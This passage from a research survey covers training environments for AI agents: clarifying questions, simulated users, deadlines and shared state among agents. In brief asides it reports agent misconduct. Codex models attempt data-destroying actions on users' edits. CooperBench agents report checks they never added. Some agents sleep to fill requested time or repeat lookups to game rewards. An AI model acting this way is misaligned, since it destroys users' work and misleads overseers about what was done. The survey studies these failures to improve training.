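- Interaction: the agent gets the summary and must question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who has the original issue and knows which files need changing.

Claude 3.5 Haiku fixed 26.8% of the issues when it could ask about missing details. This was 74% better than its result when it lacked the details and could not ask, and about 80% of its result when it had them from the start, which implies rates of roughly 15% and 34%. Removing the details therefore eliminated more than half of its successes, and asking questions recovered about 60% of the loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reached about 80% of its full-detail result by asking, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

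These models asked questions because the prompt required it. In a second experiment, the agent received either the original issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and a strong prompt told it that success depended on having every detail.

| Model | Failed to ask when needed (neutral / strong) | Asked when not needed (neutral / strong) |
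|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 18% | 8% / 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81% / 10% | 0% / 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97% / 66% | 0% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 94% | 30% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 6% | 46% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the stronger prompt. Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen never asked.

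The models also asked different kinds of questions. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked about things a user would know, such as which input fails. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user couldn't supply. When forced to ask questions, Qwen asked roughly six per task and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they got nearly the same amount of information.

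The experiment probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of asking, because few people write a report designed to be unsolvable and few can name the files that need changing. Memorized knowledge may instead make both look smaller. In one hidden run, Qwen recited web standards and wrote a correct fix with little exploration of the code. OpenAI found that models remember parts of this benchmark, so an agent may already have known some of the missing details.

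Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested newer models. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks, and gave some agents a tool for asking a simulated user. The results for MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, show the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts:

| Model | Complete instructions | One detail missing (with questions) | Two details missing (with questions) |
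|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% (73.7%) | 38.7% (80.6%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% (71.1%) | 43.5% (72.6%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% (68.4%) | 40.3% (77.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% (76.3%) | 35.5% (67.7%) |

The drops are large partly because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could all solve with complete instructions, and because half of the altered versions were ones that agents had failed in every trial. The recovery is more informative, although the percentages seem to be based on only 38 and 62 tasks. It shows that models from late 2025 could make good use of the answers they received. They were worse at judging when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked too often, and the Gemini models asked too rarely.

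Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. Agents often confidently misinterpreted a phrase like "the file", but a missing detail was easier to notice. The vaguely described calendars in Calendar Gym may have caused problems for the same reason.

### How a language model plays the user

To have a language model play the user, the builder writes a private brief, such as "you want to return the lamp but keep the shade, and you don't remember the order number". The model then produces each message from

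u_t ∼ p(u | b, h_t)

where b is the brief and h_t is the conversation so far. The agent sees the messages but never the brief.

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, tests agents this way. The same arrangement works for training, and in *Aligning Autoresearch* researchers from Meta and several universities use simulated humans in reinforcement learning to make research agents better at working with people. The danger is that the agent adapts to the simulator's habits instead of to people's.

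### Simulated customers compared with people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tests this by replacing τ-bench's simulated customers with paid participants. The participants received the same briefs for 165 airline and retail tasks and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups did every task, so the results show how much people differ.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, up to 77.8%. GPT-4o's messages show some of the differences:

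| Share of the user's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

Simulators also tended to give a name, email address and order number at once, where a person might say only that she needs help with a return. The agent and the tasks were the same throughout, so the difference in success must come from the users or from chance. The study doesn't show which habit matters most, though giving all the details at the start seems a likely candidate, since the agent then doesn't have to ask for them.

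More capable models aren't reliably better at simulating people. On an index of resemblance to people, human groups scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.7) beat GPT-5 (72.4). In a small trial, a prompt describing how people behave made some of GPT-5-mini's habits more human but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

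*Lost in Simulation* used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, with GPT-4o as the agent. A task's level was its success rate over five runs with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. The researchers then measured the average error of the simulation as

E = Σ w_i |s_i(people) − s_i(simulated)|

where s_i is the agent's success rate at level i and w_i is that level's share of the human sessions. The absolute values keep errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. For participants in the United States, E was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and, by construction, 50% with simulated users.

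On the tasks that always failed in simulation, people succeeded 30.8% of the time. Some of this is chance, because a task that fails five times may well succeed on the sixth attempt. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tasks with 60% success in simulation, where people succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The agent's average across the benchmark's retail tasks was about 68%, so more simulated runs of these tasks would be more likely to raise the 60% figure than lower it.

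The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the user. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A nine-point improvement between two versions of an agent could therefore come entirely from a change of simulated user.

Results also varied by dialect. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less accurate for the second group. Differences between participants from India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

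The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, and the user alone for 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore work on the agent's execution and overlook misunderstandings. However, the human participants were following a brief, and people are more likely to forget parts of a brief than what they themselves want to buy. Both studies share this limitation, and real customers might be easier for an agent in some ways and harder in others.

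### User models trained on recordings

Developers could instead train a model on what users actually wrote, as with UserLM-8B, which learned to write the user's side of a conversation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports scores for four models fine-tuned to imitate users or behave more like humans, including UserLM-8B. They scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B (69.5), so their small size alone can't explain their low scores.

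When things went wrong, UserLM-8B reacted more like a person than most simulators did. But it put nearly twice as many identifiers in each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with the four models than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following a brief, not to greater realism.

These models did poorly, but the result is a weak test of the idea because none of them had trained on recordings of people doing tasks like τ-bench's. The researchers reserved their own recordings for testing and recommend collecting a separate set for training.

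Recordings also contain what the user wrote but not what she wanted, so the user model's answer to a new question may contradict her real goal. A developer could reduce the problem by having a language model infer the user's brief from each finished session, then training the user model on the brief and messages together. The brief would still miss any wish that the user never mentioned.

### When to guess and when to ask

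Pu and colleagues list three costs of a question: it interrupts someone, it holds up the work, and too many questions erode the user's trust. A simple calculation shows when these costs are worth paying. Suppose the agent's best guess is right with probability p. A correct result is worth V, a wrong one costs L, and asking costs c but always gets the right answer. Asking is better when V − c is greater than pV − (1 − p)L, which simplifies to

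c < (1 − p)(V + L)

When the guess is 90% likely to be right and V is 1, asking is worth a cost of up to 0.1 if a mistake would be harmless (L = 0). If a mistake would send a confidential invitation to the wrong Maria (L = 9), asking is worth a cost of up to 1.

Ordinary training rewards get several of these quantities wrong. With a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is zero, so a harmful guess is penalized no more than an unfinished task. If the environment has no user, a question only uses up a step, and the agent learns never to ask. This may be what happened to Qwen 3 Coder, though Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't test its training. If a simulated user answers questions without any penalty to the agent, c is zero, and the agent has no reason to look anything up itself.

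Teaching an agent when to ask therefore requires some training tasks with a missing detail that the user can supply and others with nothing missing. The reward must include a penalty for each question, and a larger penalty for a harmful mistake than for stopping. It should also give credit for finished work, otherwise the agent can use questions to put off risky edits, as Composer did. *Asking What Matters* (2026) refines this approach by measuring how much different kinds of information affect success on software tasks and basing its training objective on the results.

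Even a good reward can only reinforce clarifying questions that appear in the rollouts, so a developer would first have to get the model to produce some, by prompting for them or training on worked examples.

Rewards for looking things up can also encourage needless lookups. Turing's sample reward function for Calendar Gym gives a point for every successful tool call and a bonus of 0.2 while the session is under five steps. If a developer added these up, an agent could get a higher reward by looking up the same calendar repeatedly, which is one of the failures Turing reports.

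Grading is also less reliable when the user is a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's grader marked as failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Participants couldn't see the database, so some of them were surely mistaken about what the agent had done. But the grader gives the same score to a partly finished task and a botched one, so an agent that asked a good question and then made one small error would get no credit for asking.

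## Time, delay and events the agent did not cause

Most training environments work in turns, with no time passing between them, so they leave out delays such as a user's slow reply. A simulated user answers an agent's question immediately, but a real user may take a few hours, and by then a meeting slot that was free may be taken.

### What a turn-based environment leaves out

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, write the difference as two loops. In the usual, synchronous loop, the agent reads the state s_t, thinks for as long as it likes and chooses an action a_t. Only then does the environment move to

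s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)

where T is the transition rule. In the real-time loop, the environment moves on after every interval Δ, and if the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the environment applies an empty one. When Δ is long enough, the second loop behaves like the first.

Even a simulation of a long job can be turn-based. According to *ARE* (2025), which introduced Meta's Agents Research Environments, the clock in Vending-Bench advances only when the agent acts. The simulation delivers purchases and other events in one batch each morning.

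Turn-based environments leave out several ordinary features of office work:

- Deadlines. "Offer Maria Monday if she hasn't accepted by noon" requires the agent to act at a particular time.
- Slow jobs. A data export may take an hour, and the agent has to decide whether to wait or do something else.
- Notifications. Maria's reply arrives while the agent is busy with another errand.
- Expiring information. A free slot or a price is correct when the agent reads it and wrong later.
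- Work that resumes after days. Training episodes usually end when the agent stops, so it gets no practice at picking up last week's plan.

### How quickly information goes stale

Suppose changes to the system arrive independently at an average rate λ. The probability that none arrives during a time t is exp(−λt), so the state has changed with probability

P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

If an agent's steps each last 40 seconds and the calendar it uses changes once every five minutes on average, the expected number of changes per step, λt, is 40/300, or 0.133. The probability of at least one change, P, is 12.5% per step. Over 30 steps, which take 20 minutes, λt is 4 and P is 98%, so an agent that reads the calendar at the start and writes to it at the end is almost certainly working from an outdated copy. Rereading it one step before writing lowers the risk to 12.5%, but more frequent checks can't lower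 it further. To keep the risk below 5%, the information would have to be no more than about 15 seconds old.

Most changes won't affect the errand. If only one in 20 does, the risk over 30 steps is 18%. Changes also come in bursts, so a daily average understates the risk on a busy Monday morning.

The same formula shows when it pays to think longer. If a decision is right for the state the agent read with probability q, it is right and still current with probability q·exp(−λt). This assumes that any change makes the decision wrong. Compare an agent that takes 10 seconds and is right 80% of the time with one that takes two minutes and is right 95% of the time:

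| Rate of relevant changes | Quick agent | Slow agent |
|---|---|---|
| One every five minutes | 77% | 64% |
| One an hour | 80% | 92% |
| None (turn-based training) | 80% | 95% |

In turn-based training, extra thinking never makes a decision outdated, so an agent has no reason to learn when to be quick.

### Gaia2 and its clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, run on Meta's platform, in which an agent uses a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. A builder schedules events, such as an incoming email or a cancelled cab, at fixed times or relative to other events. The events occur whether or not the agent is ready, and the time the model spends generating text counts on the simulated clock. By default, the agent gets notifications about messages, emails and calendar changes. These enter its context only at the start of a step, so if an email arrives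 while the agent is thinking, the agent isn't notified until the next step.

In one task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering the cab, and must order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. If an action changes something, the grader compares it with the actions annotators specified. It accepts a timed action only if the agent takes it within a set window.

The percentages below are averages over three runs:

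| Model | Execution (long series of actions) | Adaptability (reacting to changes) | Time (meeting deadlines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 19.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 38.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 17.5 | 7.3 |

More reasoning doubled GPT-5's score on Execution but reduced its score on Time to zero. Froger and colleagues repeated the Time tasks without counting the time spent generating text. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 8.1% to 26.7%, so slowness had lowered the more capable model's score by more.

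Slowness doesn't explain all the failures, since GPT-5 still failed about two-thirds of the tasks. Some tasks need several actions at nearly the same time, which the benchmark's harness can't fully handle because it makes one call at a time. Faster servers would also raise the scores without any change in training.

These results are old, and newer ones give little information about deadlines. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no submission later than September 2025, and its best Time score was 8.5%. Small models' overall scores have improved a great deal. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports an overall score of 43.3 for a model that runs on consumer hardware, slightly above the 42.1 of GPT-5 with high reasoning. But Meta ran that test itself, and its scorecard doesn't give a separate Time score.

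### Training in a world that doesn't wait

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in three games that continue while the model thinks. The paper's system, AgileThinker, combines quick reactions with slower planning, and it did better than agents that used only one of the two as the games became harder and faster.

Schneider and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the games Frogger and Snake, once in turn-based versions and once in real-time versions, and measured time by the number of tokens the model generated. The table shows the rewards in Snake as they added each part of their method:

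| Training | Game moves every 200 tokens | Every 100 tokens | Every 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Real-time | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Plus new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Plus a gradual increase in speed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The third row addresses a problem with simply running the old loop in real time. If the agent gets no new observation until it acts, it may keep planning around an obstacle that has moved. Training for the last row began with 1,600 tokens between moves and cut that interval by about 20% every 40 training steps until it reached 50 tokens. On a Snake task left out of training, the full method scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60 at the three speeds.

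This controlled comparison, of a kind the field trials lacked, is strong evidence that turn-based training can leave an agent unprepared for an environment that changes while it is deciding what to do. It is less clear how much of this applies to office work, because an office agent seldom has to react within 50 tokens, and counting tokens leaves out delays from slow tools and busy servers.

### How well agents judge their own time

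A language model has no internal clock. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) explains that a model receives only tokens, and that the time each token takes depends on hardware, batching and the network, none of which appear in the prompt. When asked beforehand how long a task would take them, GPT-5 typically gave an estimate 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o one 3.6 times too high. After some multi-step tasks that had run for ten minutes, GPT-4o gave their duration as 30 seconds.

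Newer agents can look up the time with a tool, but they differ greatly in how they use it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, took 222 tasks and told agents how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours:

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
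| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was told to work. The difference between Fable and Astra remained when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped their harnesses, so it comes mainly from the models. A poor score isn't always a fault, because someone who asks for an hour's work may be happy with a finished answer after ten minutes. A good score can also mislead, because in 14 of 158 Astra runs whose transcripts were clear enough to judge, the agent appeared to finish and then slept.

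### Plans that have expired

An agent can have access to the current time and still fail to take it into account. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested whether 18 models would call a tool again after time had passed between messages. The models sometimes relied on outdated information and sometimes ignored information that was still valid.

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and returns at least a month after its date to ask how to spend the evening. Four of the five models tested showed their reasoning. In 342 of their 346 replies, the reasoning mentioned that the date had passed, yet 116 of those replies still treated the appointment as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 58 of 87 replies and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 84, so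 the problem may be disappearing. Errors were no less frequent after four months than after one.

Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the errors from 71 to 28 in 118 matched cases. A note stating that the appointment date had passed reduced them from 73 to 0 in 123, so it seems sensible for the harness to compare the dates. However, with the note, 102 of 189 replies used words associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had said whether the user went. The test may exaggerate the problem because its saved notes included an old plan to rest "tonight" and resume the next day, which is easy to misread a month later.

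### Results that arrive during other work

An agent that delegates work creates asynchronous events of its own. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper that reports passing tests just before another helper changes the code. The report is then out of date, but the agent receives no notice of this.

On average, nine agents completed 26.0% of 200 tasks when results arrived one at a time during the work and 29.7% when all the results arrived together at the end. All nine did worse with results arriving during the work. The benchmark controls how results are delivered to create difficult situations, so the difference is not an estimate for ordinary work. The completion rates also don't account for the time spent waiting for all the results. Agents had the most trouble with duplicate reports and failed helpers. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plan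 after every result improved their scores for handling results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points out of 100.

### Harnesses that don't block

In a simple harness, a slow tool stops the agent from doing anything else, including answering its user. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) describes a harness that waits for a set interval, then moves the call to the background and gives the agent a job number. When the job finishes, the harness delivers the result and wakes the agent if necessary. The tools need no changes, and the agent doesn't have to keep checking whether the job is done.

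*Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) proposes letting an agent issue tool calls before it has all the information, while the harness holds sensitive calls until the agent confirms them. An agent could then prepare Maria's invitation while the user is still typing, and change the time before the invitation is sent.

A better harness gives the agent more choices, but the agent still has to learn how to choose. *AsyncTool* (2026) tests this skill by delaying tool results while an agent has several tasks, so it must decide whether to wait or switch. A similar environment could also be used for training. An agent that has only had instant replies might mistake "still running" for a failure and repeat the call.

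### Rewards for being on time

One way to teach an agent punctuality is to reward success only before a deadline, as Gaia2's grader does. Another is to subtract a small cost c for each second T that the agent takes:

r = success − cT

A time penalty is riskier than it looks with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts at a task succeed, their rewards differ only in the time penalty cT, and c cancels out of the advantages. Even a tiny penalty then pushes the model towards the fastest attempt about as hard as a difference between success and failure would. The fastest attempt may be the one that skipped a final check of the calendar. Penalizing only time beyond a reasonable limit would reduce this danger. A reward for filling the whole requested time has the opposite weakness, because an agent could earn it by sleeping.

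Measured time also depends on how busy the training servers are, so using it makes the reward depend partly on luck again. A developer can avoid this by counting a fixed time per token. At 50 tokens per second, for example, 2,000 tokens count as 40 seconds. But Garikaparthi points out that some providers offer the same model at several speeds, so an agent trained at one speed may run at another. Varying the rate between tasks would help. Roboticists do something similar in delay-aware control, where they train policies with constant or random delays. Liu and colleagues recommend delay-aware control in their position paper.

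### Speeding up the clock

If a task involves waiting until noon tomorrow, a developer won't want 64 sandboxes to sit idle for a day. On Meta's platform, a call to a wait tool makes the simulation jump from one event to the next, so simulated hours pass in minutes. This works because all the apps are simulated and share one clock.

Real tools don't follow the simulated clock. If simulated time runs 60 times faster than real time, a software build that takes 30 seconds appears to take half an hour. If the clock jumps to Friday, a live web search still returns today's results. A developer can stop the simulated clock while a real job runs and then add the job's actual duration, but the job doesn't finish any sooner. Skipping ahead is safe only while nothing real is running, and the sandbox can't control the clocks of outside services. Fast simulated time therefore suits invented offices much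 better than close copies of production that use real software.

Companies have begun to sell environments that run on a clock. TrustList's *Reific* (2026) describes a startup whose environments stream data from wind farms, bioreactors and computer clusters while the agent works. Reific claims that training an open model on them raised the share of unseen tasks the model fully solved from 25.6% to 39.5%. No independent test has confirmed this, and the gain could have come from practice with that kind of data rather than from the clock.

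## Shared state and other actors

Other people or programs make many of the changes that happen while a slow agent is working. For example, a colleague edits the calendar, a customer cancels, or a second agent finishes its job first. Shared state means the files, databases, calendars and code branches that several people or programs can read and change. A typical training sandbox has no shared state because each rollout gets a private copy of everything.

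In a private sandbox, the next state s′ follows the transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which involves no actions but the agent's own. If a second actor with policy π_2 is also at work, the agent faces

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_2(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the other actor's action. The agent usually sees neither b nor π_2, so it has to allow for changes it didn't make. Training alone gives it no reason to. An unfamiliar file in its sandbox is probably left over from one of its own earlier steps, and deleting it costs nothing because the next reset restores everything. In a shared folder, the same file may be a colleague's morning of work.

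OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the session. Training alone in a private sandbox is a plausible cause, since an unexpected change there is usually the agent's own mistake, but there could be other causes.

### The lost update

Suppose two agents each process an order for the same lamp, and the shop has ten in stock:

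| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Stock in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
| 3 | Subtracts one, writes 9 | | 9 |
| 4 | | Subtracts one, writes 9 | 9 |

The shop has sold two lamps, so the stock should be 8. Both agents calculated correctly, and neither received an error. Database researchers call this a lost update. The result violates serializability, which requires the outcome to match what the agents would have produced by working one at a time in some order. Here either order gives 8. In a test for *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry without any protection, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

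A lock prevents this by reserving the record for agent A until A finishes. An agent has to take the lock before it reads the record. If B reads first and locks the record only to write, it will still write the 9 it calculated earlier. The agent also has to release the lock afterwards, and anyone else who needs the record has to wait until it does. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, but an agent may need minutes.

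A version check lets both agents work without waiting. The record has a version number, say 41, and each agent asks the database to write 9 only if the version is still 41. A's write succeeds and changes the version to 42, so the database rejects B's. B should then read the stock again and write 8. An agent that has learned to treat errors as temporary faults might instead resend its 9 with the new version number, which would lose A's update.

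With separate branches, each agent edits its own copy and software merges the copies later. No agent has to wait, but conflicts stay hidden until the merge and may go unnoticed even then. If the stock were a line in a text file, both copies would have changed it from 10 to 9. Git, the most widely used version-control program, accepts identical changes without a warning, so the merged file would contain 9. Someone still has to check that the merged result makes sense.

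The simplest solution for the lamp is a tool that lets agents send the command "subtract one" instead of "write 9", so the database can apply both agents' changes. But an agent that repeats "subtract one" after a timeout may subtract twice, whereas writing 9 a second time changes nothing if no one else has written in between.

Agents can also interfere without writing to the same record. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a company's services. Agent A had to find and repair every service with a faulty version of its software, while Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services. A listed the services before B's copy existed, and B copied the faulty version before A repaired the original. Both reported success, but the faulty copy stayed in place, ready to receive customers' traffic at the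 next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version. Giving each agent its own objects to edit wouldn't have helped, because they never edited the same one. A could have caught the error when its final check listed the new copy, but it judged the copy to be outside its assignment.

### Two coding agents compared with one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can coordinate through conversation. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries, and each has two compatible features that usually require changes to the same code. Two agents each see one feature, work in separate containers, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

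Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the solo rate. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall was inevitable if each extra agent brought an extra feature. If each agent independently succeeded 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in 69% of pairs, 57% of groups of three and 47% of groups of four. The actual fall was steeper, so agents probably interfered with each other more as their number grew.

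The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. This reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise their success rate. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of the runs that opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of the others. In one failed run, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the two parts merged cleanly but didn't work together.

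Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes:

- Wrong expectations (42%). One agent had explained what it was doing, but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. The results included duplicated functions and overwritten changes.
- Broken commitments (32%). An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the merged code didn't contain the check.
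- Poor communication (26%). For example, one agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer.

They suspect training contributes to the first problem. Models learn to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that can't see its partner's branch has to rely on the partner's description of it. This explanation is untested, and the missing check shows that distrust is sometimes justified. Agents could avoid relying on trust by pasting the relevant code into their messages.

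CooperBench also doesn't let either agent see the merged code, so neither can run it and fix what broke, as programmers normally can. The halved success rate is therefore good evidence that these 2025 models coordinated badly through messages, but weaker evidence about teams that integrate their work as they go.

A newer benchmark, ParallACT, varies what the agents can see and the order in which they work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) reports that a single agent given all the requests solved most tasks, while parallel agents did substantially worse. Telling an agent that it had a peer didn't help significantly, and adding a message channel recovered only a small part of the lost performance.

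### Large parallel runs

Developers have nevertheless got large groups of agents to build working software. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes Cursor's first attempt, in which all agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got through about as much work as two or three. Replacing the lock with version checks was more reliable, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

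Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes Cursor's final design, which separates planners from workers. Planners divide up the project, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the repository without contacting other workers. The system made up to about 1,000 commits an hour and wrote most of a web browser in a week. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, many agents tried to fix the same fault and got in each other's way. Cursor therefore accepted a small, steady rate of errors and recommends a final clean-up before release.

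Commits per hour don't measure the quality of the code. Fortune (2026) called such systems buggy, incomplete and expensive, and Lin says the browser was never meant for outside use. The accounts also don't include a single-agent run with the same budget, so they don't show how much the extra agents added.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. They produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

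This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among the agents. They got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel because it was one large task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random majority of the kernel's files on each attempt, so that each agent met different bugs in the remaining files. He reduced the agents' need to negotiate by changing their environment rather than retraining the model or teaching them to negotiate.

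### Agents among competitors

Other actors may also want something different from what the agent's user wants. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which assistant agents buy meals or building work for customers, and other agents represent the businesses. A customer's benefit from a purchase is

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise.

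Assistants running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit when they were given the three best matches. When assistants did their own searches, the total benefit was lower if they got more results. In the restaurant market, going from three search results to 100 reduced it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. All of them tended to accept the first proposal, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much advantage from replying fast as from making a good offer.

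An agent could learn this habit by training in an environment with no other actors. A tool there sends one reply to each request, so accepting the first suitable reply saves steps and loses nothing. In a market, the first reply comes from the fastest business, which may not have the best offer. But Bansal and colleagues didn't test where the habit came from, and they note that models may also inherit biases from the human data they train on. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by delivering all the offers together, without retraining any agents.

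### Concurrency controls or multi-agent training

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor teamwork are ordinary concurrency problems, which locks, version checks and isolated copies can address. They cite CAID, a coding system whose agents succeeded 55.5% of the time in a shared workspace and 63.3% with separate copies that the system checked before merging. A single agent succeeded 57.2% of the time, so parallel work slightly lowered the success rate in the shared workspace but raised it with separate copies.

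Lyu and colleagues' results also favour controls, but not the classical ones, locks and version checks. On ten workloads designed to cause conflicts, agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials. Agents using locks ran just 1.04 times as fast as agents working one at a time, and often deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked. Agents using version checks, which made them start again after a conflict, were slower than agents working one at a time and used 1.83 times as many tokens.

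CoAgent, the researchers' own system, notifies an agent when someone changes information it has read. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. Agents using CoAgent were 1.4 times as fast as agents working one at a time, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of their correctness. They needed no special training, and even a cheap model misjudged whether a change mattered in only 5% of trials. CoAgent only works if everyone's changes pass through its software and it can undo a misplaced action. It would miss a colleague's direct edit to a file, and it can't unsend an email.

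In CooperBench, agents had isolated copies and a check at the merge, yet they did much worse than one agent. Such controls can stop one agent from erasing another's work, but they can't make two designs fit together. Yang and colleagues' diagnosis therefore seems to fit lost updates, but not broken promises and unanswered questions between agents.

OpenAI's response to the destructive habit described above is the most direct example of the training remedy. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits while GPT-5.3-Codex worked, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex harness, so any improvement may not be due to training alone. The reward must also be designed carefully, because an agent could earn it by keeping an accidental edit that the user would want it to point out.

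Other evidence for training is indirect. *CoRe-Code* (2026) found that training a planner and a coder together produced better programs than prompting them to cooperate, but the two divide a single job and don't compete for shared files. Khatua and colleagues saw a few pairs of agents divide up the files or negotiate a plan unprompted. This is promising because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs. However, in their survey, Li and colleagues consider existing training environments poorly suited to multi-agent work.

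Training several agents at once is also less stable, because every update to the partner changes π_2 in the formula for T′, which changes the environment the first agent is learning to handle. GRPO would also reward an agent for happening to get a helpful partner. A developer could avoid both problems by keeping the partner fixed and scheduling the same edits in every rollout of a group, but the agent might then learn that partner's conventions instead of general caution. Yang and colleagues expect the hardest case to be agents from different companies that have never trained together.

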